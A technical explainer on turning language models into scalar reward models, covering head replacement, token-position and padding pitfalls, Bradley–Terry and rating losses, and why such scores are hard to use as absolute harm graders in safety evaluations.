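# Converting Language Models into Scalar Reward Models, and How Reliable They Are as Graders

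## Language models, reward models and automated graders

A reward model assigns a number to a prompt and a response, and is trained so that the number reflects how good or safe people judge the response to be. Developers usually make one from a language model by replacing its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number, then training the result on human or machine judgments. Developers first used reward models to train other models. Safety researchers now also use them, alongside other automated graders, to count how often a system gives harmful responses when there are too many responses for people to check. How far to trust such a count depends on what the model's score measures and how often it is wrong.

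### The parts of a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Wollowski (2024), in *Transformers*, illustrates this with the phrase "Thanks for all the", after which the model assigns a probability to "fish" and to every other possible next word. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

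For example, the prompt might be "How do I pick a lock?" and the response "Slide a tension wrench into the keyway." A tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, would turn the pair into fewer than twenty tokens. The model processes them as one sequence, with the prompt first.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers) at each token position and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector using the vectors at earlier positions. The stack is called the backbone, and its output vector at a given position is the hidden state at that position. For example, the version of OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) has 36 layers, hidden states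 of 1,280 numbers, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

Information moves from left to right, so the hidden state at "tension" depends only on the prompt and "Slide a tension". The hidden state at the last token of the response is the only one that depends on the whole exchange, which is why that position matters later.

The output head turns a hidden state into a prediction. It is a matrix with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. If *h* is the hidden state and *w*ᵢ the row for token *i*, then

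score of token *i* = *w*ᵢ · *h*

probability of token *i* = exp(score of *i*) / sum of exp(score of *j*) over all tokens *j*

The dot product in the first line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The softmax in the second line turns the scores into positive probabilities that sum to one. At "tension", a decent model would give "wrench" a high score and "banana" a low one. The system writes text by picking a token according to these probabilities, appending it and running again.

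The output head's only input is the hidden state. A developer can replace the head with a different final layer that receives the same input, and train that layer to compute something other than the next token.

### Where reward models came from

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, giving it a number (the reward) for what it did, and adjusting it so that high-reward behaviour becomes more likely. This works well when someone can specify the reward, as with the score of a video game, but nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a considerate answer. Having a person rate every attempt is impractical because these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, people judge a small sample of attempts, and developers train a model to predict those judgments and supply the reward from then on. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,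 compares this reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that developers train it on human preferences and can change it.

The modern version of the method began with simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors watch pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and pick the clip in which better things happened. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than absolute scores in some domains, and they were just as useful for learning. Judgments on under 1% of the system's interactions were enough to train it. The reward models were small purpose-built networks. The Atari one had four convolutional layers over the screen image, a layer of 64 units, and a single scalar output.

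Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text. A reward model for text needs to handle language, so they started from GPT-2 and added a scalar head, a linear function with random initial weights that turns the model's final output into a reward. They credit the general recipe to Radford and colleagues (2018), who had fine-tuned pretrained language models for other tasks. Labelers saw four continuations of a text and chose the best. About 5,000 choices were enough for stylistic tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone; for summarization the team used 60,000. They too had tried asking for absolute scores, and found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently.

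In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues focused on summaries of Reddit posts. They added a randomly initialized linear head to a model they had already fine-tuned to write summaries, then trained it to score summaries using human choices between two summaries of the same post. They released a dataset of almost 65,000 of these comparisons. They used the score as the reward in reinforcement learning and for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N summaries and the system keeps the one with the highest score. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained against this reward to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, people preferred its summaries to the references 43% of the time.

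In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the approach from summaries to instructions of all kinds. Their reward model was a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a scalar output in place of the unembedding layer, also called the output head. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 training prompts. The team used only a 6-billion-parameter reward model, partly to save computation and partly because training at 175 billion parameters could be unstable. Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times its size. The usual reward model design today is still close to this one, and Lambert gives a linear head on the last token's hidden state as the default.

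### Ranking responses and grading them

All four of these projects used the score to compare responses and pick the better one. Using it in a safety evaluation to judge whether a single response is harmful is a larger change than it looks.

Suppose a reward model scores the lock-picking instructions at 1.3 and a refusal, "Sorry, I can't help with that", at −0.4. Best-of-N selection keeps the instructions, and it would still keep them if 10 were added to both scores. Both sets of scores fit the comparisons used in training equally well, because under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Christiano and colleagues therefore call the position of their rewards "underdetermined" and their scale "arbitrary". Neither affects which response is chosen. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models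 in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes the more general point that, for selecting among sampled responses, it is enough to learn the reward up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any change to the scores that keeps their order.

Reinforcement learning uses slightly more information than the order of the scores. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the trained model drifts from its starting point, so the size of a score difference determines how much drift an improvement can justify. Adding the same constant to every score still makes no difference.

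To grade a single response, with no second response to compare it with, someone has to pick a threshold and treat everything on one side of it as harmful. A threshold has no meaning unless the scale has a fixed position, and the choice of what scores zero varies between these models. Ziegler and colleagues set the average score of the original model's own samples to zero. Stiennon and colleagues used the human reference summaries for this, and Ouyang and colleagues used the responses their labelers had written as demonstrations. A response that scores above zero in the InstructGPT reward model is therefore rated better than the average demonstration, but it may still be harmful.

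Normalizing the average doesn't ensure that scores are comparable across prompts. Each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, so the loss would stay the same if the scorer added one constant to the scores of all responses about locks and a different constant to those about bread. A good bread recipe could score −2 while the lock-picking instructions score 1.3. In practice, a single network handles all prompts and probably keeps their scores on roughly similar scales, but training on comparisons doesn't require it to. An evaluation that applies one threshold to hundreds of prompts relies on the scales being similar.

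An absolute scale also needs an agreed meaning. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first when producing the training data, so a helpful answer to a dangerous question can get a high score. For harm, they collected separate yes/no flags on individual responses, such as whether a response contained violent content or gave harmful advice. They had earlier asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. Comparisons let labelers avoid that problem, but anyone who counts harmful responses has to deal with it, for example when reporting an attack success rate (the share of harmful requests for which a grader marks the tested model's response as harmful).

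### Three kinds of grader

A scalar scorer is a language model with a scalar head, which outputs a number. The grade is that number or, more often, the result of comparing it with a threshold. A verdict-token judge keeps the language model's original output head. The evaluator asks it a question such as "Is this response unsafe?" and takes the grade from the answer token it predicts or from that token's probability. A generative judge writes an assessment before giving its grade, for instance a few sentences on whether a response's lock-picking advice would help a burglar.

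Published taxonomies mostly divide these models differently. *RRC* (2026) sorts mainstream reward models into "discriminative" ones, which are scalar scorers, and "generative" ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same two labels and counts both token probabilities and written critiques as generative. Yet *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) treats a model whose reward is the probability of the token "Yes" as a variant of the explicit reward model, the class that has the linear head. Because taxonomies classify the verdict-token judge differently, giving it a separate name is clearer. The generative judge is also called "LLM-as-a-judge", though people use that phrase for almost any language model prompted to evaluate something.

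*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists one more type, the implicit reward model. This is an ordinary language model that keeps its output head and uses no separate head or verdict. Its reward for a response is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability it gives the response divided by the probability a reference model gives it.

### Measures of error

Pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the scorer gives the preferred response the higher score. Random guessing gets 50%. The ceiling is usually well below 100% because people disagree about which response is better. In the InstructGPT project, labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the reward models agreed 72.4% of the time with the labelers they had learned from. Pairwise accuracy suits ranking, but it can't show where to set a threshold because it depends only on the order within each pair.

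Grading can go wrong in two directions. A false positive is a safe response that the grader marks as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful response that it marks as safe. Imagine 1,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Graded harmful | Graded safe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 80 | 20 (false negatives) |
| Safe (900) | 90 (false positives) | 810 |

The grader misses 20 of the 100 harmful responses, a false negative rate of 20%, and wrongly grades 90 of the 900 harmless ones as harmful, a false positive rate of 10%. Precision is the share of responses graded harmful that are harmful. Here it is 80 out of 170, about 47%, so more than half of those responses are harmless, even though the grader is right about 89% of all responses. Precision also depends on how common harmful responses are. If only 10 of the 1,000 responses were harmful and both error rates stayed the same, precision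 would fall to about 7%.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Researchers therefore often report a scorer's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not depend on choosing a single threshold. The curve plots the share of harmful responses caught against the share of safe responses wrongly flagged at every threshold. If higher scores mean more harmful, the AUROC is the probability that a random harmful response scores above a random safe one. A reward model trained on quality gives higher scores to better responses, so the sign of its scores has to be reversed first. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what random guessing would give.

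AUROC resembles pairwise accuracy, but it compares harmful and safe responses that typically answer different prompts, so a scorer whose scale shifts between prompts will do worse on AUROC than on pairwise accuracy. AUROC also doesn't measure whether anyone chose a sensible threshold. If every harmful response scores above 3 and every safe one below 3, the AUROC is 1, but an evaluator who sets the threshold at 5 will miss every harmful response that scores between 3 and 5.

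A scorer is calibrated when the confidence it implies matches how often it is right. For example, if a verdict-token judge is calibrated, about 90% of the responses to which it assigns a 90% probability of "unsafe" are unsafe. For a reward model trained on comparisons, the confidence is about pairs of responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score difference of 1.1 implies a 75% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, and the reward model is calibrated if people prefer that response in about three quarters of such pairs. A scorer can order responses well without being calibrated. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* recommends methods that improve the ordering even where they yield no calibrated probability, which is reasonable advice for choosing the best of N responses but less useful for estimating the number of harmful responses from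 their scores.

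## Replacing the output head with a scalar head

To turn a language model into a scalar scorer, a developer removes the output head and attaches a vector *u* with as many numbers as a hidden state. The score of a response is then

*r* = *u* · *h* + *b*

where *h* is the hidden state at the last token of the text and *b* is a constant that many implementations leave out. The backbone keeps its architecture and, at the start, its weights. The formula is simple, and most failures come from the details around it, such as reading *h* from the wrong token.

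### The forward pass

Take the lock-picking question and its one-sentence answer again. The software first wraps both in the model's chat template, a fixed pattern of marker tokens that shows where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The tokenizer cuts the result into tokens. The backbone then runs over the whole sequence once and produces a hidden state at every position. The scorer ignores all of these except the last and takes its dot product with *u*. In pseudocode:

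```
text         = chat_template(prompt, response)  # closes with an end marker
tokens, mask = tokenize(text)                   # mask: 1 = real token, 0 = padding
H            = backbone(tokens, mask)           # one hidden state per position
last         = sum(mask) - 1                    # counting from 0, padding on the right
r            = dot(u, H[last]) + b
```

The backbone ends with a layer normalization (LN) that rescales the hidden state, so *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a library for inspecting reward models, writes the last line as *u* · LN(*h*) + *b*. In this section, *h* means the vector after that normalization. The constant *b* doesn't affect comparisons, but it sets the scale's zero point. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used *b* to give the human reference summaries an average score of zero in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a reproduction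 of the summarization work by Stiennon and colleagues.

A scalar head is much smaller than the output head it replaces. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so its output head has 128,256 × 4,096 weights, about 525 million. A scalar head for the same model has 4,096 weights. The conversion removes about 6.5% of the model's weights and leaves the other 7.5 billion in place. Many models use a single matrix both as the output head and to turn input tokens into vectors, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes. In these models, removing the output head saves no memory because the backbone still uses the matrix for its input.

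Without an output head, the model can't generate text. If an evaluator appends "Why did you give that score?" to the lock-picking exchange, the scorer returns another number, for the longer text. The evaluator also can't get a 1-to-5 rating or a yes/no verdict by asking for one. Changing the prompt can still change the score, because every prompt token can influence *h*. Adding "Rate only how dangerous this answer is" will probably change the score, but the new score may not measure danger, because ordinary reward-model training doesn't teach the model to treat such a sentence as a grading instruction.

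### Reading the score from the right token

The last token is the natural place to read the score, since no earlier hidden state covers the whole exchange. Training can give a stronger reason to read it there. Huang and colleagues computed the loss only on the score at the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a text, so training did not push the scores at other positions towards sensible values.

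They print the scores along one summary, which ends with "leave me alone?". The score is −4.87 at the first token, −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end token, which is the only valid score. In the examples they looked at, scores before the end token were almost always negative. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) likewise finds that standard reward models give largely incoherent scores partway through a response.

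A missing end token can therefore make a score unreliable. The scorer still outputs a number, but takes it from a position where it was never trained to give a score. If the summary above broke off after "alone", the scorer would return −1.83 instead of 0.65.

End tokens are most easily lost when a length limit cuts a response off. Huang and colleagues call the reward of such a response "undefined" and replace it with a constant −1 during reinforcement learning. This works for training, where it also discourages rambling, but it would make little sense in a safety evaluation, because a response can be harmful long before the cutoff. An evaluator could add the missing end token, but the scorer would then grade a response that stops mid-sentence as if it were complete, and it may have been trained on few such responses.

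Padding causes a different error. Software usually scores many texts at once in a rectangular batch and fills up the shorter rows with padding tokens. The pseudocode above, like Lambert's example code, finds the last real token by counting the real tokens and subtracting one, which works only if the padding is on the right. If the padding is on the left, the code picks the wrong token without raising an error message. For example, if a row has ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and the text has six tokens, the real tokens are at positions 4 to 9, but the formula gives 5, the second token of the text. That token is probably part of the template's opening, which is the same for every response. If the text takes up half the row or less, the formula gives the position of a padding token.

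Whether padding goes on the left or the right has little effect on the score when the code handles the mask and the position correctly. In Huang and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, the average score differed by about 0.0005 between the two, while scores on the validation set had a standard deviation of about 1.9.

It is also common to use the end token as the padding token. Code that finds the first padding token and steps back one position will then stop just before the true end. In the summary above, it would read 0.24 instead of 0.65. Huang and colleagues advise against the practice because fine-tuning code ignores padding, so a language model trained this way never learns to produce the end token, and its responses often run on until they hit the length limit.

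### Initializing and loading the head

Huang and colleagues initialized each weight in the new head by drawing it from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(*d* + 1), where *d* is the length of the hidden state. For *d* = 4,096, the standard deviation is about 0.016. If the numbers in *h* are around 1 in size, the 4,096 small random terms add up to a score that is also around 1 in size, so the scores are random but not extreme when training starts.

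*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends initializing value heads, which are similar layers that predict future reward during reinforcement learning, with small random values or zeros. Zeros also work for a reward head with a single linear layer, because the first update to *u* depends on the hidden states and not on *u*. But they fail for deeper heads, because if both layers of a two-layer head started at zero, each would keep the other from updating and the head would never learn. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) initializes its two-layer head with small random weights.

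Random initialization is also a hazard when loading a trained scorer. If the saved file stores the head under a name that doesn't match the loading code, common software creates a new random head and only prints a warning. The backbone is still the trained one and the scores look normal, but the head multiplies *h* by random weights. Loading the model twice without fixing the random seed reveals the problem, because the two copies will give different scores. Scoring a few pairs whose correct order is obvious is another useful check. A stronger one is to reproduce published benchmark scores, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) did for seven models in *Poolwise*, a study of how well reward models select responses across prompts. Their results were within one percentage point of the published scores, which a random head would be very unlikely to achieve. They also rescored three models on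 a different type of graphics processor at higher numerical precision, and the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.9996 or above, so ordinary hardware differences are a minor concern by comparison.

### Which weights to train

Freezing the backbone and training only the head takes the least compute. The hidden states stay fixed, and training adjusts the direction *u* so that preferred responses score higher than rejected ones. This can work only if the original model's hidden states already represent the relevant difference linearly.

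At the other extreme, the developer trains every weight. *CRISP* (2026), a project on cultural norms, attached a randomly initialized linear head to each of two Alibaba Qwen3 models and trained the full models for two epochs (passes through the data). Full training can adapt the hidden states to scoring, but it needs far more memory because the usual optimizer stores two extra numbers for every weight it trains.

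Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lies in between. It freezes each large weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that means training 131,072 weights instead of 16.8 million. The developer can later recover the original language model by removing the additions and restoring the original output head. After full training, the developer can recover it only from a saved copy.

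Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *SparseRM* that a frozen backbone can be enough. They trained a small head on hidden states from Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, leaving the model itself unchanged. The head ranked 94.7% of pairs correctly on SafeRLHF (safety preferences), 90.3% on a set of red-teaming prompts, and 93.6% on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). They used only about 1,000 training examples per dataset and tested on held-out pairs from the same source. With so little data, training a large number of weights is as likely to hurt as to help. The result shows that the hidden states already contained the information needed to rank these pairs, but it doesn't settle whether freezing or training the backbone works better with 100,000 comparisons or on unfamiliar text.

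### Which checkpoint to start from

Developers can start from a base model (trained only to predict text), a model trained further as a chat assistant, or an existing reward model. Two groups compared starting points within the Llama 3.1 8B family. Both included Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with published checkpoints from each stage of its training: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) on preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning.

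*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained each scorer on one small preference dataset and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) trained on about 350,000 pairs and reported the best run for each checkpoint. On most of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, the scorer has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gets 25% rather than the 50% it gets on pairs.

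| Starting checkpoint | RewardBench (Ahrabian and colleagues) | RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 72.8 |

The base model scores lowest in both columns. One likely reason is that a chat model already knows the template's markers, while a base model may have rarely seen them. The gap is widest on safety in Ahrabian and colleagues' results, where the base model scores 64.7 and Instruct scores 84.6. In Malik and colleagues' results, the score rises only from 82.7 to 89.6. Perhaps the larger preference dataset made up for some of what the base model lacked, though the two benchmarks also differ.

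The two groups disagree about the later stages. Ahrabian and colleagues found that Tulu 3 scored four points lower after DPO and reinforcement learning than after SFT alone, and suggest that this later training slightly degrades other abilities. Malik and colleagues saw no such loss. It is sensible to start from a chat model and to test several if the budget allows.

Neither comparison covers starting from an existing reward model, which Malik and colleagues mention as an option for developers who retrain their reward model as the language model improves. This keeps the trained head instead of starting from a random one. If the new model has a different purpose, such as grading harm when the old one was trained on helpfulness, the old head may be a poor starting point, and a new one could be safer.

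### Other heads and backbones

The head can have several outputs. Ahrabian and colleagues also trained scorers that predict separate ratings for attributes such as correctness and verbosity, with one row of weights for each. Five attributes on Llama 3.1 8B take 20,480 weights. To get a single score, they multiplied each rating by a fixed weight and added the results. This is equivalent to using a single vector *u* that is the weighted sum of the five rows. Separate ratings can therefore add something only if someone looks at them individually or if training on them changed the backbone.

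A two-class head, with one output for "safe" and one for "unsafe", is also a scalar head in disguise. Applying the softmax to its two scores gives

probability of unsafe = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*u*₁ − *u*₀) · *h*))

where *u*₁ is the row for "unsafe" and *u*₀ the row for "safe". Only the difference between the rows matters, and a score of zero corresponds to a probability of 50%. Unlike the zero of a reward model trained on comparisons, this one has a meaning for a single response, although the probability may still be badly calibrated.

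Other designs also produce scores before the end of the response. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which predict at every token whether the final answer will be correct, and process reward models, which grade each step of the reasoning. The early verifiers for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, had an even smaller scalar head than the one above. They kept the output head and added two trainable numbers, a gain and a bias, to turn its output into a score. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) reads a score at the end of each sentence. Sentence boundaries must be located carefully because a tokenizer can merge characters from either side of one into a single token.

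*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* trains the score to be meaningful at every token, so that the final score can be split into each token's contribution. In a scorer trained on safety, the score should then drop at unsafe passages, which would help a person checking why a response scored badly.

*You Only Judge Once* puts several responses into one sequence and reads a score at the end of each. This saves computation, but in a left-to-right model each response's hidden state also depends on the responses before it, so its score can change with them. That is a drawback for evaluations that need to grade each response independently.

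The backbone can also be a bidirectional encoder, in which every position attends to the whole text, so a score can come from the first token or from an average over all of them. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, tried both with ModernBERT, an encoder of 150 or 400 million parameters, and got disappointing results. Labelling every token as belonging to a good or a bad response did no better. The version she kept has no scalar head. The model is given both responses and fills in a blank with the number of the better one. Separate 400-million-parameter models for chat, reasoning and safety averaged 86.4% on RewardBench, against 91.0% for a 70-billion-parameter reward model. On safety alone the figures were 89.3% and 92.8%. Pan acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like, because the standard test scores each response separately. Her model also can't grade a single response in this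 form.

SparseRM, Liu and colleagues' main proposal, changes what the head receives. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers can often give these directions a meaning, such as a topic or a tone. The method has three steps:

1. Run preferred and rejected responses through the frozen model, and find the 128 directions that are active more often in preferred responses and the 128 that are active more often in rejected ones.
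2. Take the dot product of each hidden state with these 256 directions.
3. Train a small head on the resulting 256 numbers.

SparseRM's head has about 130,000 weights, while the reward models it was compared with had between 39 and 108 million trained weights. It reached 94.4% on SafeRLHF, 90.2% on the red-teaming set and 93.6% on TruthfulQA. SparseRM reads the 31st of the model's 42 layers, so the later layers don't need to run.

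But the chosen directions account for little of this accuracy. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with random ones, the head still reached 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%, and the head on the full hidden states matched or slightly beat SparseRM. They argue for the method based on its results on unfamiliar text. They used each scorer to filter training data that a language model had written itself, then measured how often the resulting model favoured the better response. SparseRM beat the head on full hidden states by 1.2 points on SafeRLHF and 0.9 on the red-teaming set. These margins are small, and the team had kept the best of five training rounds in each case.

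## Training the scalar head on comparisons, ratings and labels

A new scalar head outputs arbitrary numbers. Training gives them meaning by adjusting the weights to reduce a loss, which is a penalty calculated from the model's scores and human judgments. The judgments can be comparisons between responses, ratings of single responses, or labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". Each kind calls for a different loss, so scores from two models with identical layers can mean different things.

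### Comparisons

Most scalar reward models learn from comparisons, and Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, still describe Bradley–Terry losses as the common choice. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a positive strength *p* and assumes that response 1 beats response 2 with probability *p*₁ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂). A response three times as strong as its rival should win three comparisons out of four. A linear head can output negative numbers, so developers treat the score as the logarithm of the strength, *p* = exp(*r*). Lambert then divides the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(*r*₁):

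P(1 beats 2) = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))) = σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)). Training looks for the weights that make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product of all those probabilities into a sum of penalties, one for each comparison:

loss = −log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where response 1 is the one the labeler preferred

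Suppose two answers to the lock-picking question score 1.2 and 0.4, and the labeler preferred the first. The difference is 0.8, so the scorer's probability for that choice is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the labeler had preferred the other answer, the loss would be −log 0.31 = 1.17. Adding 100 to both scores gives 101.2 and 100.4, which still differ by 0.8, so the probability and the loss stay the same.

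The derivative of the loss is −(1 − σ(Δ)) with respect to the preferred response's score and +(1 − σ(Δ)) with respect to the rejected one's, where Δ = *r*₁ − *r*₂. In the example both have size 0.31, so the loss pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down equally. With a linear head, the gradient with respect to *u* is −(1 − σ(Δ)) (*h*₁ − *h*₂), where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the two hidden states. The head's constant *b* cancels in Δ, so comparisons never train it.

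The factor 1 − σ(Δ) is the probability that the scorer gave to the response the labeler rejected. It is 0.05 when the preferred response leads by 3, 0.5 when the scores are equal, and 0.95 when the preferred response trails by 3. By this formula, the largest gradients fall on pairs that the scorer ranks in the wrong order, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) places them on pairs with similar scores. This speeds up learning when the scorer is wrong, but it also means that a wrong label on an obvious pair produces a larger gradient than a correct label on the same pair.

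The loss also keeps falling as the preferred response's lead grows, from 0.049 at a lead of 3 to 0.0025 at a lead of 6. A large network can therefore lower its loss by widening the leads on pairs it has already learned. For this reason, developers usually make only one pass through the data. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an NVIDIA study by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), found that further passes drastically raised the loss on held-out pairs.

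Statisticians developed the Bradley–Terry model for contests in which each player competes many times. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* gives the example of a chatbot leaderboard with 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. In reward-model data, a response typically appears in only one comparison, which is too few to estimate a separate strength for each response. The method still works because the scorer computes every score from a hidden state with the same weights, so what it learns from one pair carries over to others. With a frozen backbone and a linear head, training is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between hidden states.

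Some projects collect rankings instead of pairs. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs, and Lambert notes that shuffling these into the dataset as if they were independent makes the reward model overfit. Ouyang and colleagues kept all the pairs from a prompt in one batch and averaged their losses. Another option is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as repeatedly choosing the best remaining response. The probability of each choice is a softmax over the scores of the remaining responses. With two responses, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

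### The missing zero

Comparison data cannot determine what a score of zero should mean, because adding 100 to both scores does not change the predicted preference. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* proves that, with enough data and under certain assumptions, the learned reward converges to the true one only up to an additive constant.

When each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant *c*(*x*) to the scores for each prompt *x* does not change the loss, as with the earlier responses about locks and bread. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls a reward model a proxy learned from comparisons, "not an absolute measurement device".

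Such scores can be far from an intuitive scale. Wang and colleagues' best reward model gave the responses in RewardBench scores from −33.5 to 2.65. A response that scored −15 was as likely to be the preferred one in its pair as the rejected one, so that score is no evidence of whether a response is good or bad.

The judgments can also lose information about how good each response is on its own before training begins. Wang and colleagues made annotators pick a winner even when two responses seemed equally good. Annotators could mark both as invalid, for example when both gave the wrong time in Singapore, but the team left those judgments out of the training data. A comparison between two harmful responses records only which one people preferred.

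Comparing responses to different prompts would tie the prompts' scales together, because *c*(*x*) no longer cancels when the prompts differ. With enough such pairs, only one constant, shared by all prompts, would remain unknown. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* finds no theoretical reason to stay within one prompt, and argues that mixing prompts improves the labels because the responses differ more in quality. In its simplest model, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly, rising to 77.8% if the spread in quality doubles. The argument depends on people being able to judge across prompts as well as within them. That is doubtful for helpfulness, where someone might have to compare a bread recipe with a proof, but people can reasonably be asked which of two responses to unrelated prompts is more dangerous.

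### Strength of preference

Annotators often record how much better the preferred response is. Meta's Llama 2 used this by adding a margin *m* to the loss:

margin loss = −log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂ − *m*)

If *m* is 3 for "much better", the preferred response has to score 3 points higher than the other before the loss falls to 0.69, which is the plain loss at a tie. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit had diminished with scale.

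Wang and colleagues proposed multiplying the loss by the strength instead:

scaled loss = −*m* log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

Scaling the loss is equivalent to repeating a "much better" pair three times in the data. Suppose the annotators judged a response much better and its score leads by only 1. The margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94, but their gradients are similar, at 0.88 and 0.81. If the response instead trails by 3, the gradient is 1.00 for the margin loss and 2.86 for the scaled loss. The scaled loss therefore puts extra weight on serious mistakes, while the gradient of the margin loss can never exceed 1. Wang and colleagues also expect the scaled loss to cope better with labeling errors, since people make more errors when the preference is slight.

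Annotators' response times may also indicate how strong their preferences are. *ResponseRank* (2025) includes a baseline that converts the time an annotator took into an estimated difference between two scores, then fits the scorer to that difference with squared error. A control shuffles the times between pairs to check that any gain comes from the times rather than the form of the loss.

None of these methods gives the scores a fixed zero point, because they too depend only on score differences. Training with a margin also changes how those differences translate into preference probabilities, so a lead of 0.8 no longer corresponds to a 69% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response.

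### Ratings

If annotators rate each response on a fixed scale, the scorer can predict the rating *y* directly. The usual loss is the squared error:

loss = (*r* − *y*)²

If four people rate the harmfulness of a response from 0 to 4 and give 0, 0, 0 and 4, the total squared loss is 16 for a score of 0, 12 for a score of 1, and 48 for a score of 4. The best score is 1, the average rating, although nobody chose it. The mean is always the best score because the derivative of the total loss, 2 × the sum of (*r* − *y*), is zero only when *r* equals the mean. When the network can't distinguish between several responses, it likewise does best by predicting their average rating.

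When the model is trained on ratings, adding 100 to a score greatly increases the loss. The ratings therefore determine the scale's zero and unit, and training on them adjusts the constant *b*. In Wang and colleagues' data, a helpfulness rating of 4 means perfectly helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 0 not helpful. Scores from their regression models typically stayed between 0 and 4 and can be read on that scale.

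Squared error treats the steps of the scale as equal. Going from "harmless" to "borderline" counts as much as going from "borderline" to "harmful", which annotators may not intend. An ordinal loss uses only the order of the categories. In the standard version, training learns a cut-off *θ* between each pair of neighbouring categories along with the score:

P(rating is above category *k*) = σ(*r* − *θ*ₖ)

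Suppose the cut-off between harmless and borderline is −0.5, the one between borderline and harmful is 1.5, and a response scores 0.8. The chance of a rating above harmless is σ(1.3) = 0.79 and the chance of a harmful rating is σ(−0.7) = 0.33, which leaves 0.45 for borderline. If the annotator chose borderline, the loss is −log 0.45 = 0.79. Adding 100 to the score and to both cut-offs would not change the probabilities or the loss, so an evaluator can interpret the score only if the developer publishes the cut-offs with the scorer.

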